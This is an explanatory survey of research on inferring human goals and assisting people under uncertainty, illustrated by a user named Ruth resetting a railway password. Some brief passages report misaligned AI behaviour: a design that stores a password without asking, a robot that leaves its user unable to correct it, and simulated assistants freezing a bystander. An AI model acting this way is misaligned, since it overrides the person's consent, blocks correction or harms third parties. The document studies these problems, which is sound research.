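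Looking inside the brain could distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he will. She calls in both cases, even though her reward function in one is the negative of her reward function in the other.

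If Alice were a computer program, an observer might be able to tell what she wants by reading her code. In one version, a variable named for her chance of winning is calculated from the cards, and she calls when it is above one half. In the other, it is calculated from Bob's behaviour, and she calls when it is below one half. So the result about behaviour doesn't extend to all possible evidence. But the observer has to trust that each variable means what its name suggests, and neurons have no names. A brain scan could show that Ruth was searching for a password only if somebody had already worked out which brain activity counts as searching for one.

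### Giving credit for competence

Another reply is to look for simple wants that the person pursues competently, instead of the shortest description of the wants and the planner together. This does rule out the bad explanations of Ruth's behaviour. If she wants nothing, she does no better than someone clicking at random. If she wants each key press, her wants are as complicated as her policy. If she wants the reverse of what she does, she is hopelessly incompetent. A wish to visit York is simple, and she usually fulfils it.

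Both conditions are necessary. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that limiting only the complexity of the wants does not rule out the by-rote pair, whose reward function is as simple as possible. Requiring only competence does not rule out the key-by-key pair, in which Ruth never makes a mistake.

The reply shows that their result depends on how an observer measures simplicity, and that a better measure can avoid all the examples they built. But that measure assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want, which is a normative assumption. Somebody also has to decide how much competence should count. If it counts for too much, the observer will conclude that a player who keeps losing races wants to lose. The next section describes a proposal for scoring goals by competence and simplicity.

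### Success in narrow tasks

The inverse planners described earlier often identify the right goal, which does not contradict the impossibility proof. Christiano agrees that goal inference works in narrow domains, where people behave fairly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He expects it to work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

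These successes are consistent with the proof because each system starts with assumptions about the planner. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that systems that learn a reward function from human feedback always rely on a model of how people form preferences, whether or not their designers state it. If people don't behave as the model assumes, the system may learn a poor approximation of what they want. The researchers tested whether they could influence people to express their preferences in a way that fits the model better.

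Researchers can also estimate wants and mistakes together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach with language models as the subjects. However, good predictions can identify the right combination of wants and planner (the way someone turns wants into actions) only among the planners that the researchers allowed for. That may be enough in a gem maze, where the possible goals are few and the researchers know which one is true. They would have much less reason to trust their list of planners for someone's whole life, and even a nearly correct planner can lead to large errors.

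### Whether language models already make these assumptions

Language models might have learned people's normative assumptions from text. A model can learn that most people would call Ruth's resets a nuisance, because what people say about her is also behaviour for it to predict. The proof still applies, since the text doesn't establish that an assistant should treat those opinions as correct. But a designer could add that single assumption.

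*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) found that language models and people make very similar inferences from others' choices. The study used 47 choices between groups of items. For example, someone who picks one candy over two others probably likes it more than someone who picks it over a single other candy. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking of how strongly each choice showed a preference correlated at 0.97 with people's rankings. The correlation was 0.87 when the items were electric shocks.

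The models also seem to have learned the common human tendency to overestimate how rational other people are. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict people's choices between gambles, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the highest average payoff, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. An assistant with this bias would probably explain Ruth's behaviour much as a typical onlooker would, but it might also treat some of her mistakes as deliberate.

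Newer models know a good deal about what people want in general. For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of life stories that differed in income, length of life and other details, then asked GPT-5.4 and about 2,900 Americans which life they would prefer. The researchers estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in 86 to 92 per cent of pairs. It can't have copied the answers, because the survey results were not yet public. These results are averages over a population, though, and the researchers say they can't establish whether a model could do the same for a particular person. This kind of general knowledge would make it look very unlikely that someone loves password resets, but it wouldn't show why Ruth goes to York.

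Models may be less reliable when they have to choose goals for themselves. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared people with five models, including GPT-5. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept repeating one solution or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. Asking a model what it would do in Ruth's place may therefore be a poor way to find out what she wants.

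*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of which explanation a model chooses. In its example, a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of these doctors happen to practise family medicine. The choices fit a wish for clear explanations and a wish for family doctors equally well, so no amount of similar data would separate the two. The patient must then choose between a specialist who explains things well and a family doctor who doesn't.

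The researchers gave nine widely used models 5, 20 or 40 choices with this structure and asked what the person would choose once the two features no longer coincided. The models' predictions matched the underlying value only 30 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the rate somewhat, but not to 50 per cent.

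## Looking for human goals inside a predictive world model

Suppose an AI system has learned so much about Ruth, and about people in general, that its world model can predict what she would do in almost any situation. It is then close to the observer Christiano imagined, but it still needs an assumption to infer her goals from her behaviour. One proposed formula favours goals that are simple and that she pursues well. Steiner doubts that such a formula has a single right answer to find, and would have the system compare many partial descriptions of what she wants.

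### Scoring a goal by competence and simplicity

Jeremy Gillen and two colleagues set out the formula in a 2022 blog post, *Finding Goals in the World Model*. They imagine a system with separate parts:

1. A world model learns to predict what the system will observe. Its training rewards nothing but accuracy.
2. An "Agentometer" and a program that recognises the operator (the one person the system serves) estimate what policy that person follows, according to the world model.
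3. A "Utiliscope" turns those estimates into probabilities for different utility functions. A *utility function* plays the same role as a reward function, but here it scores whole sequences of the world model's internal states.
4. An action selector searches for actions that the world model expects to lead to high scores. The designers connect it only when the inferred utility function is good enough.

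The estimate of Ruth's policy can draw on much more than her log. A world model that has learned from psychology papers and other people's behaviour could predict what she would do in situations she has never been in.

To measure how well a policy π serves a utility function U, Gillen and colleagues compare it with policies picked at random:

g(π | U) = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well as π, judged by U)

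Each policy's result is an average over many possible worlds. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as Ruth's, her g is 10. The probability of a utility function then depends on g and on its Kolmogorov complexity, K(U):

P(U) ∝ 2<sup>g</sup> × 2<sup>−K(U)</sup>

So each extra bit of competence doubles a goal's weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The post's wording describes g as the log of the probability, without the minus sign, but the formula is correct. *PreDCA*, a summary of the work by Vanessa Kosoy that inspired the proposal, divides 2<sup>−K(U)</sup> by the probability that a random policy does at least as well, which is equivalent.

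Here is how three utility functions for Ruth might compare, with invented numbers:

| What Ruth wants | Random policies that do as well | g | K | g − K | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket to York | 1 in 2<sup>25</sup> | 25 | 20 | 5 | 96.2% |
| As many new passwords as possible | 1 in 2<sup>16</sup> | 16 | 18 | −2 | 0.8% |
| Exactly the key presses she makes | 1 in 2<sup>400</sup> | 400 | 400 | 0 | 3.0% |

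The weights are 2<sup>5</sup>, 2<sup>−2</sup> and 2<sup>0</sup>, or 32, 0.25 and 1. Ruth scores poorly at collecting passwords because she gets only one a month, while someone who wanted them could reset their password all day. If the minus sign really were missing, the formula would favor the goals she pursues badly, making a wish for passwords 2,048 times as likely as a wish for a ticket.

The last row is the key-by-key explanation from the previous section, in which Ruth's goal is about as complicated as her whole policy. If the random draw is weighted toward simpler policies, the chance of drawing hers is about 2<sup>−400</sup>, so g and K nearly cancel. Kosoy uses this argument in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) to answer Armstrong and Mindermann.

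The cancellation is fragile, however. If we multiply g by 1.1 to give competence slightly more weight, the key presses score 40 and the ticket 7.5, so the odds favor the wrong answer by about 6 billion to 1. Gillen and colleagues don't expect equal weights to be right, and suggest finding better ones by testing the method on simpler agents. They would also like an explanation's weight to rise with g only up to a point and then fall, because people are capable but imperfect. That change would count against any explanation in which Ruth never makes a mistake.

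They expect the formula to handle irrational behaviour, because a mistake usually lowers g by less than the penalty for lengthening the goal to include it. Ruth's mistake is a harder case, since "and reset the password every month" is a short addition and she does it reliably. But the formula also covers worlds in which she remembers her password. If the world model predicts that she would then sign in without resetting it, she would be doing badly at a goal that included resets. The method could therefore infer Ruth's goal correctly if the world model is accurate about situations that haven't happened.

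Gillen and colleagues also hadn't settled which worlds the system should use to compare policies. If it uses its current beliefs, it may have to start the comparison at a moment when the person is about to die and no policy makes much difference. If it favours simple worlds, it will give most weight to how well people would do in extremely simple and unrealistic ones.

### Finding the person in the model

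The formula takes Ruth's policy as an input, but no part of a neural network is labelled "Ruth". Gillen and colleagues say it is unclear, even in principle, how to find all the programs that a neural-network world model is running. They considered searching through its subnetworks, or through pairs of regions in the space of its internal activity, but neither search is practical. The system also has to replace Ruth's policy in the world model with a random one and predict the results. Their trial avoided these problems by using a tiny example in which the agent was already separate from its environment.

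There is an answer in theory. Oesterheld (2016) proposed a Bayesian way to assign a utility function to an object in a physical world. Kosoy and Appel later defined an operation called the bridge transform in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. It takes a hypothesis about the universe and works out which computations the universe is running. A program counts as running if the world would look different had the program given a different output. Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, gives the example of a robot that moves left if a program outputs 0 and right if it outputs 1. Changing the output would change the robot's path, so the program must be running somewhere.

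Kosoy builds on this test in a protocol called PreDCA, which stands for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance:

1. *Detection.* The AI finds every agent that could have prevented it from existing. If Ruth switched it on, she is one of these precursors. So is a cat that could have chewed through the power cable, and so are distant aliens who could have invaded.
2. *Classification.* It narrows these down to the user, for example by requiring close causal contact with the AI and a value of g within the human range.
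3. *Assistance.* It infers the user's utility function and acts on it. It uses only the person as they were before the AI started, so it gains nothing by changing what they want.

Classification is necessary because many things pursue simpler goals than people do, and pursue them better. Gillen and colleagues mention chess programs, evolution and thermometers. The railway's sign-in page would be another example, since it lets in only people with the right password and hardly ever fails. A formula that rewards competence and simplicity could easily rank the page above Ruth.

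One commenter on the post wondered why anyone would need the formula if they had tools that could find Ruth in a neural network. Such tools would show which part became active when the system was talking to her, and her preferences could be read from that part. A co-author replied that the formula requires less understanding of the network, because it measures what a computation achieves and ignores how it works. It should therefore still work if the system came to represent people in a way no human would recognise. This is an advantage, but nobody can use the formula without first finding a way to list the computations.

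Gillen and colleagues also didn't know which measure of simplicity to use, or how to recognise a good one. The system would measure simplicity in terms of its own concepts, which may not match Ruth's.

Kosoy has since revised PreDCA and renamed it twice, most recently to Computational Superimitation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* identifies a problem that a better search would not solve. An observer can presumably infer a person's exact utility function only if that person already plans perfectly, and a perfect planner doesn't need help. For anyone else, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of the AI's better planning. Kosoy hopes that the benefit would still outweigh the errors if the AI had much more computing power than the person.

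Even a perfect planner's behaviour may not reveal its goals. Kosoy conjectured that any two utility functions that explain an ideal agent's behaviour must be equivalent in a limited sense. A later note on the article says that the conjecture is false as stated, although other versions may be true.

Gillen and colleagues ended their post with their own doubts. Gillen now thought the main danger was that learned parts of the system would develop their own goals, which had earlier seemed a side issue. The second author now doubted that a system built from separate parts in this way would ever become generally intelligent, and expected a powerful search process to emerge inside a single trained network instead. The third was more worried about choosing the priors and wanted more experiments.

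Another problem, raised by a commenter, is that the system might have no reason to ask questions. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that Ruth wants the assistant to store her password. Doing what she wants is worth 100 and doing the opposite is worth −100, so storing the password without asking has an expected value of 20 and leaving it alone has an expected value of −20. Asking first should be worth 100, because the assistant would then do the right thing either way. But if it evaluates every outcome using its present mixture of beliefs about her, asking gives it a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth 20 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth −20. That averages 4, so it would store the password without asking. The design has to let the assistant account for how her answer would change its estimate of what is good for her.

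### Preferences that help to predict people

*Reducing Goodhart*, a series of blog posts by Steiner, starts from the way people already talk about each other's wants. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone tries to maximise it. In one of Steiner's examples, trainers rewarded dolphins for each piece of trash they removed from their pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard trash and tear it into smaller pieces.

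The trainers obviously wanted a clean pool. Steiner says we know this because we make a simple model of the situation, including the trash, the fish and the trainers, and the trainers' behaviour makes far more sense in that model if they want the pool clean. But a person is a physical system that we can model in more than one way, and different models can assign the same person different wants. On this view, even if we knew the exact state of Ruth's brain, several accounts of what she wants might still be acceptable.

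Steiner proposes *competent preferences* in place of true values. A preference is competent if including it in a model of someone helps predict their behaviour in many situations without making the model much more complicated. One way to measure this is to count the bits the whole model saves in predicting the person and subtract the bits needed to describe the model.

Suppose that a wish to go to York saves 60 bits in predicting Ruth's log and takes 15 to describe, for a net gain of 45. A love of new passwords saves another 20 bits and takes 12 to describe, so we should include it in the model too. But if the model already includes her bad memory, which predicts both the same password resets and her failed logins at the bank, the love of new passwords saves almost no bits, so we should leave it out.

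Calling a preference competent is a little misleading, because the person doesn't have to be good at getting what they want. Steiner says that someone who has only ever had one banana at a time can competently prefer two, as long as that preference helps explain how they react. The driver who keeps losing races can competently want to win. Competence in this sense differs from Gillen and colleagues' g, which goes down whenever the person does badly. A preference is incompetent if it changes with the wording of the question or the order in which the person hears the arguments.

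The model also needs a sensible account of what a person can do. Steiner points out that some physically possible series of actions would cure cancer, but failing to take it doesn't show that anyone favours cancer. Similarly, Ruth's fingers could type the right eleven characters, but her failure to do so doesn't mean she would rather stay signed out. Steiner relies on common sense to decide which actions count as available and admits that a full theory would have to replace it.

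A competent preference is not always an important one. People can choose snacks consistently while being confused about the things they care about most. A system that ranked preferences only by how well they predict behaviour might therefore serve Ruth's taste in sandwiches better than her hopes for her career.

### When models of the same person disagree

Steiner compares these preferences to the ideal gas law, which is useful within its range but doesn't explain everything. Each preference covers only part of a life, so they can conflict, sometimes because they belong to models on different scales. "I like dancing" belongs to a model that divides the day into activities such as dancing or taking the bus. "I like the taste of sugar" belongs to a model of brief sensations. Both preferences may be competent, but an assistant that combined them badly could conclude that Steiner should stay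 at home and eat sugar all day.

Always using the most detailed model wouldn't solve this, because in enough detail a person is just matter obeying physical laws, and the system might conclude that whatever they did was what they wanted. People also have views about which descriptions of them are fair. Steiner calls these *meta-preferences*, and they include opinions about which habits are addictions and how to resolve conflicts between wants. Ruth would surely object to a model in which she loves resetting passwords, and her objection should count against that model.

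This makes the method circular, since the system needs to know Ruth's preferences to decide how to infer her preferences. Steiner accepts the circularity. The system would start with a rough model, learn how people want it to describe them and revise its model accordingly. The result would depend partly on the starting point, and somebody would at least have to tell the system to learn from people and not, for example, from evolution.

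The system should also be careful when its models of a person start to disagree. Steiner imagines ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine of them give a strange new meal 2 out of 10, but the tenth gives it 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so a system that goes by averages would serve the strange meal instead of a familiar one that all ten models score at 7. A system that gives more weight to the pessimistic models would serve the familiar meal.

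Steiner's case for caution depends on none of the ten models being true. All ten are simplifications that work for ordinary meals, so an enormous score from one of them probably means that the meal is outside the range where that model works. Averaging would be reasonable if one of the models were true and the system didn't know which.

Steiner calls the resulting view *relative Goodhart*. Under the usual version of Goodhart's law, strongly optimizing a proxy for someone's true values makes the proxy diverge from those values. In the relative version there are no true values for comparison, and the sign of trouble is that one reasonable model of what people want diverges from the others. This is more practical because a system can compare its models with each other, but not with true values that nobody has written down.

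A cautious rule that avoids unfamiliar situations can't choose between options that are all unfamiliar. In a comment on *Goodhart*, the last post in the series, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that AI will sometimes face such choices, because the future differs from the past and people will want advanced AI to invent new technologies. Steiner's proposal would then have to rely on what the system had learned about how people want it to handle such cases. Steiner lists the steps for learning and using those preferences among the unsolved problems.

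### Whether there is one utility function to find

Steiner raised this criticism in a comment on Gillen and colleagues' post. Steiner thought that looking for human-like parts of the world model that score well on agency and predictive power was a good start, but that these criteria were simple and tractable, and not the ones a person would choose after a long time watching how the AI modelled them. One of the post's authors liked the idea of modelling people as they want to be modelled but didn't know how to formalise it, and Steiner hadn't formalised it either.

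*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* contains the best reply. People often change what they do when they learn that it was irrational. Kosoy takes this as a sign that the irrationality comes from noise or from limits on computing power and information, not from what they want. Ruth fits this account well, because she would gladly stop resetting her password if someone showed her how.

Kosoy also argues that anyone who calls an AI "safe" or "good" assumes that people have fairly well-defined values. That assumption can be useful without being exactly true, just as physicists can talk sensibly about the sun's centre of mass without being able to say precisely which particles belong to the sun.

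Any reasonable way of drawing the sun's edge puts its centre in nearly the same place, and reasonable models of Ruth will probably agree just as closely that she wants to get to York. Steiner expects them to disagree about much larger questions, such as what should happen to the galaxy, where nobody formed their preferences with the whole picture in mind. People's habit of correcting their mistakes doesn't help much with those questions, because it isn't clear which answer would be the mistake.

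*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives another reason to doubt that one utility function can represent what a person wants. It argues that some human values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them, and that a person can be rational without maximising expected utility. For example, if Ruth can't say whether a year near her family is worth more than a better job, a utility function would have to assign a ranking that she doesn't have.

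Gillen and colleagues treat this as partly an empirical question. People may come close enough to maximising some utility function for the formula to yield a good approximation. If they don't, it will return a simple function whose best outcomes they would reject. Gillen and colleagues thought the first possibility more likely but had not tested it on people. Kosoy advises starting with the simplest model of a person and complicating it only when it clearly fails. That is sensible for research, but risky for a powerful system already acting on the simple model. Steiner's approach is safer in that respect but much further from something anyone could build.

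### Goals as pictures of how the world should be

In *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that a goal may be a kind of model rather than a scoring function. He describes a *goal-model* as a model of the same kind as a world model, except that it represents how someone wants the world to be. Ruth's world model represents her at home with a laptop, while her goal-model represents her in York. The idea draws on predictive processing, a theory that treats both beliefs and goals as models that generate predictions. It also makes sense of the everyday notion of getting closer to a goal, because Ruth's two models become more alike as she does so.

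Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A utility function scores every possible world, usually using a few simple features. By contrast, an architect planning a cathedral has a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together, but might not be able to usefully score every other cathedral. Similarly, a rocket locked on to a target keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

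Steering like this works best near the goal. A teenager who wants to run a large company first has to choose between careers, and Ngo suggests that people also make such choices by steering towards the kind of person they think they are. But Ruth also has to compare outcomes that fall short of her picture. If the 10:15 is full, she must choose between a later train and a more expensive one, and picturing herself in York doesn't help her decide.

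Ngo admits that the idea is still vague, partly because it isn't clear what a world model is. The post also gives no method for inferring a goal-model from someone's behaviour. One commenter described a simple, related method that already works, the decision transformer. Researchers train a network to predict records of play, such as Atari games, then specify that the player goes on to win and have it predict the next move. It plays fairly well without any utility function, but it doesn't model cause and effect or reliably choose the move most likely to lead to a win. If we trained one on Ruth's logs and specified that she ends up with a ticket, it would probably predict a password reset, because a reset has come before every ticket so far.

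Another commenter connected goal-models to plans with several levels, and added that trouble at a lower level can make someone reconsider a higher one. An observer who allowed for this could use the point at which Ruth gives up to estimate how much she wanted to go to York. If she abandons the trip after two failed passwords, she probably didn't want to go very much.

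## Helping a person without first settling on a goal

When Ruth clicks "Forgot password?", an assistant can't yet tell why she wants to get into her account. Suppose it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she wants to buy a ticket, 30 per cent that she wants to change a booking, 20 per cent that she wants to claim a refund and 10 per cent that she just wants a new password. She needs the link in the reset email in all four cases, so the assistant can help by opening that email. It has to know more about her goal only when the possible goals call for different help.

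Some researchers want assistants in general to act while uncertain about a person's goal and to ask when the answer matters. Others want to skip goal inference and give people more control over what happens next.

### Assistance games

An assistance game has two players, a person and an assistant, who share one reward function. The reward depends on a quantity θ, such as Ruth's reason for signing in, which only the person knows. The assistant looks for the policy that gives the pair the highest expected total:

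J = E[Σ γ<sup>t−1</sup> × R(state, person's action, assistant's action; θ)]

E is an average over the possible values of θ and the ways events could turn out. The sum runs over time steps t, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

The assistant starts helping while it is still unsure of θ, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule as the person acts. Asking a question is one of its possible actions, and is worth doing if the answer is likely to lead to better help. Gillen and colleagues' design seemed to lack this reason to ask.

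These games are hard to solve because the assistant has to plan for everything it might learn. Earlier tests used fewer than 20 possible goals, but Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used more than 10<sup>400</sup> in *AssistanceZero*. In their version of Minecraft, a player builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The pair gains a point for each correct change to a block and loses a point for each wrong one.

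A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Most of the assistant's early changes were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to estimate which block belongs at each position and what the player will do next, and a separate search program to choose the assistant's actions from those estimates. The assistant can dig out the foundation as soon as the player has outlined it, without knowing much about the rest of the house. It also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

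The researchers compared this assistant with two that learned by imitation. One predicted the player's next action and took it when confident, and the other also copied an expert human helper. These are the results with a simulated player, on houses that were not in the training data:

| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
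| Predicts the player | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also copies an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three helpers. They rated the helpers on a five-point scale of helpfulness: 1.7 for the assistant that copied an expert, 3.1 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

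AssistanceZero infers goals, since its network has to predict the house the person is building, but it doesn't commit to one guess. It also depends on a model of how people build. The best of these models combined planning with imitation of five real players, and assistants trained with models of near-optimal builders did worst. The method works in practice, but *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that it has no guarantee of optimal play.

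A poor model of the person can even leave them unable to correct the assistant. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. Shape A needs a block at the side next. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone, so someone building B would be equally likely to start with either block. If the robot's belief in A is 0.30 and the person puts a block at the side, the belief rises to

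(0.30 × 1) / (0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.50) = 0.46.

B is still more likely, so the robot puts a block on top and completes B. If the person had started with the top block, the robot would have been certain of B. The person therefore can't get A whatever they do. This holds whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below one third.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot treat actions as signals. Someone who wanted B and knew the robot was watching would start with the top block, because only B needs it. Starting with a side block therefore suggests that they want A. Ruth could send a similar signal by typing "York" before she signs in, but she would have to know an assistant was watching.

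### When a question is worth asking

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* describes BALI, a method for robots that help people cook. Suppose someone says they want a quick Italian dinner, then puts water on to boil. A language model suggests dishes that fit both clues and scores how useful each action would be for each dish and each stated preference. The robot adds up the scores, looks a few steps ahead and starts the sequence of actions that scores best, so it can fetch the pasta before it knows which sauce the person wants.

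BALI decides whether to ask a question by comparing its uncertainty with the cost of interrupting. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p × log p, which is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The robot asks if

H > C × log(number of possible goals).

The interruption cost C is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum.

With base-2 logarithms, H is 1.85 bits for Ruth's four possible goals, and log 4 is 2. Suppose C falls steadily from 1.2 to 0.4 in the minute after the assistant asks a question. After 15 seconds, C is 1.0 and the threshold, C times log 4, is 2.0 bits, so the assistant stays quiet. After 30 seconds, C is 0.8 and the threshold is 1.6 bits, so the assistant asks another question.

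It then picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty the most. "Is this about a journey you've already booked?" divides the goals evenly, with a booking change and a refund on one side and a new ticket and a new password on the other. On average, the answer would reduce H by 1 bit, from 1.85 to 0.85. "Do you want a refund?" would reduce it by only 0.72 bits, because the answer is probably no. But BALI simplifies the calculation by treating every answer as equally likely. Here that would raise the refund question's score to 1.14 bits, so the assistant would ask it instead of the more informative question about the journey.

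The researchers ran 967 simulated cooking sessions, using 30 recipes that they did not reveal to the robot. When the robot asked no questions, BALI's first guess at the recipe was right at 57.5 per cent of steps. With about two questions per session, this rose to at least 75.2 per cent. The robot took 4.9 needless steps per session without questions and at most 4.1 with them, while robots using other methods took 11.4 to 13.4.

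The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, so the results are weak evidence of how well BALI would work with someone like Ruth. Only three trials involved real people, all from the researchers' own group. The participants had to say each action aloud, and the robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation at each step.

BALI's rule also doesn't account for whether the answer would change what the robot does. While Ruth is on the reset page, knowing whether she has already booked would remove a full bit of uncertainty, but the assistant should open the email either way. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues make this criticism of information gain in general. Under their method, REVOIR, the assistant asks only if the expected result of asking, minus a penalty for asking, is better than that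 of acting now.

Suppose Ruth has signed in, and the assistant can open one page for her. It scores 1 for the right page and 0 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 if it asks a question. If it opens the ticket page straight away, its expected score is 0.40. If it first asks whether she has already booked, it will choose correctly 60 per cent of the time after a yes and 80 per cent after a no. Its expected score is then 0.70, or 0.60 after subtracting 0.1 for the question, so it should ask.

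The answer changes if Ruth can correct a wrong page with a loss of 0.2. Opening the ticket page is then worth 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.88, and asking first is worth 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.84. The assistant should open the page and let her correct it if it is wrong.

In a benchmark of household cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' hidden preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. The users in these tests were simulated too.

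Language models often ask too few questions on their own. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models vague requests about shopping, coding and office work. After talking to a simulated user, the models picked the intended task from 15 candidates in 22 to 32 per cent of cases, depending on the type of work. People in the same role did so in 48 per cent. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the results may understate what they can do.

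There is some evidence from real people that training an assistant can help. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), people got results closer to a reference with an assistant trained in simulated conversations than with the untrained version. They also answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, 2.81 on average compared with 4.90.

An assistant that asks the person questions still has to do some of the goal inference itself. It won't ask Ruth whether she wants a refund if it has never considered that possibility. It also has to assume that her answer is sincere and that she understood the question as it was meant.

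### Giving the person more control

Suppose that while Ruth is signed out, all four items in the railway's account menu lead to the sign-in page, so it makes no difference which she chooses. Once she is signed in, they lead to four different pages. An assistant could notice this and help her sign in without considering which page she wants.

*Empowerment* measures this kind of control. One version is the mutual information between a person's action and the state that follows:

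I(action; future state) = H(future state) − H(future state, given the action)

If Ruth is equally likely to pick each item, her empowerment is 0 bits when she is signed out and 2 bits when she is signed in.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained assistants to maximise a person's empowerment over time. They tested the assistants in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated partner that imitated human players. In three kitchens, these assistants scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3. Assistants that inferred the partner's reward scored 60.3, 6.0 and 39.2, and assistants that acted at random scored 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3. The comparison with reward inference is weak evidence for empowerment, because that version of reward inference scored about the same as acting at random in two kitchens and lower in the third.

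Myers and colleagues also proved a link between empowerment and reward. If the assistant looks far enough ahead and the person chooses by softmax with reliability β, then

√(empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × average reward.

Higher empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward. But the average is over all possible reward functions, and the proof assumes that the person's rewards are spread evenly across them. Under that assumption, Ruth is as likely to want to spend the day on the sign-in page as in York. The method doesn't estimate her reward, but its guarantee depends on a very unrealistic assumption about what people want.

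*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming. Its assistant learns to complete only text that a language model can easily predict, and to stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. In a study of 18 people, 78 per cent preferred it to an ordinary assistant with a limit on the length of its suggestions. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the ordinary assistant's, and deleted less of the text they had accepted.

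For Ruth, a similar assistant might fill in her address and leave her to choose the train. But her password resets are also predictable, so it might complete one for her every month. Christiano's objection to copying people's behaviour applies here too.

Sometimes people want fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that chooses to have a child and then has fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant should not discourage them from having the child for that reason. Ruth might want a cheap ticket valid only on the 10:15, but an assistant that maximised her options might steer her towards one valid all day. Someone who asks for a block on gambling sites wants to lose an option because they expect to regret using it. To tell these cases from an unwanted loss of control, the assistant needs to know something about the person's goals.

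Someone also has to decide which outcomes count as different. If Ruth were equally likely to pick any of 100 fonts for her screen, the choice would add 6.6 bits of empowerment, while an even choice between York and Leeds would add 1 bit. Myers and colleagues measure the control a person exercises in practice, so fonts that Ruth never changes would add nothing. But if she enjoyed changing them, fonts would still score higher than destinations.

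Another choice is whose control to increase. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant helping one user in a small grid shared with a bystander. They generated 400 layouts and compared each assistant with one that acted at random. Depending on the assistant's abilities, maximising the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts. Inferring the user's goal and acting on it did so in 49 to 96 per cent. The highest figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps, possibly because they treated the bystander's movements as interference. Among the more capable assistants, maximising empowerment was clearly safer for the bystander than pursuing an inferred goal, but it still did harm in many layouts.

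### Following the norms of a role

A good travel agent shows the price before taking payment and doesn't add insurance the customer didn't ask for. The agent can do this without knowing why the customer is going to York. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that AI systems should likewise follow standards suited to their social roles, instead of trying to satisfy inferred preferences. A system with a narrow job would follow the norms of that job, and a general assistant would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant.

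The main reason is that preferences change over time and depend on the situation, so they aren't a stable target for a general assistant. The proposal still allows reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. Everyone with a stake in a system would help negotiate its norms. For a ticket assistant, this would include passengers and the railway, who might well disagree about how hard the assistant should push insurance.

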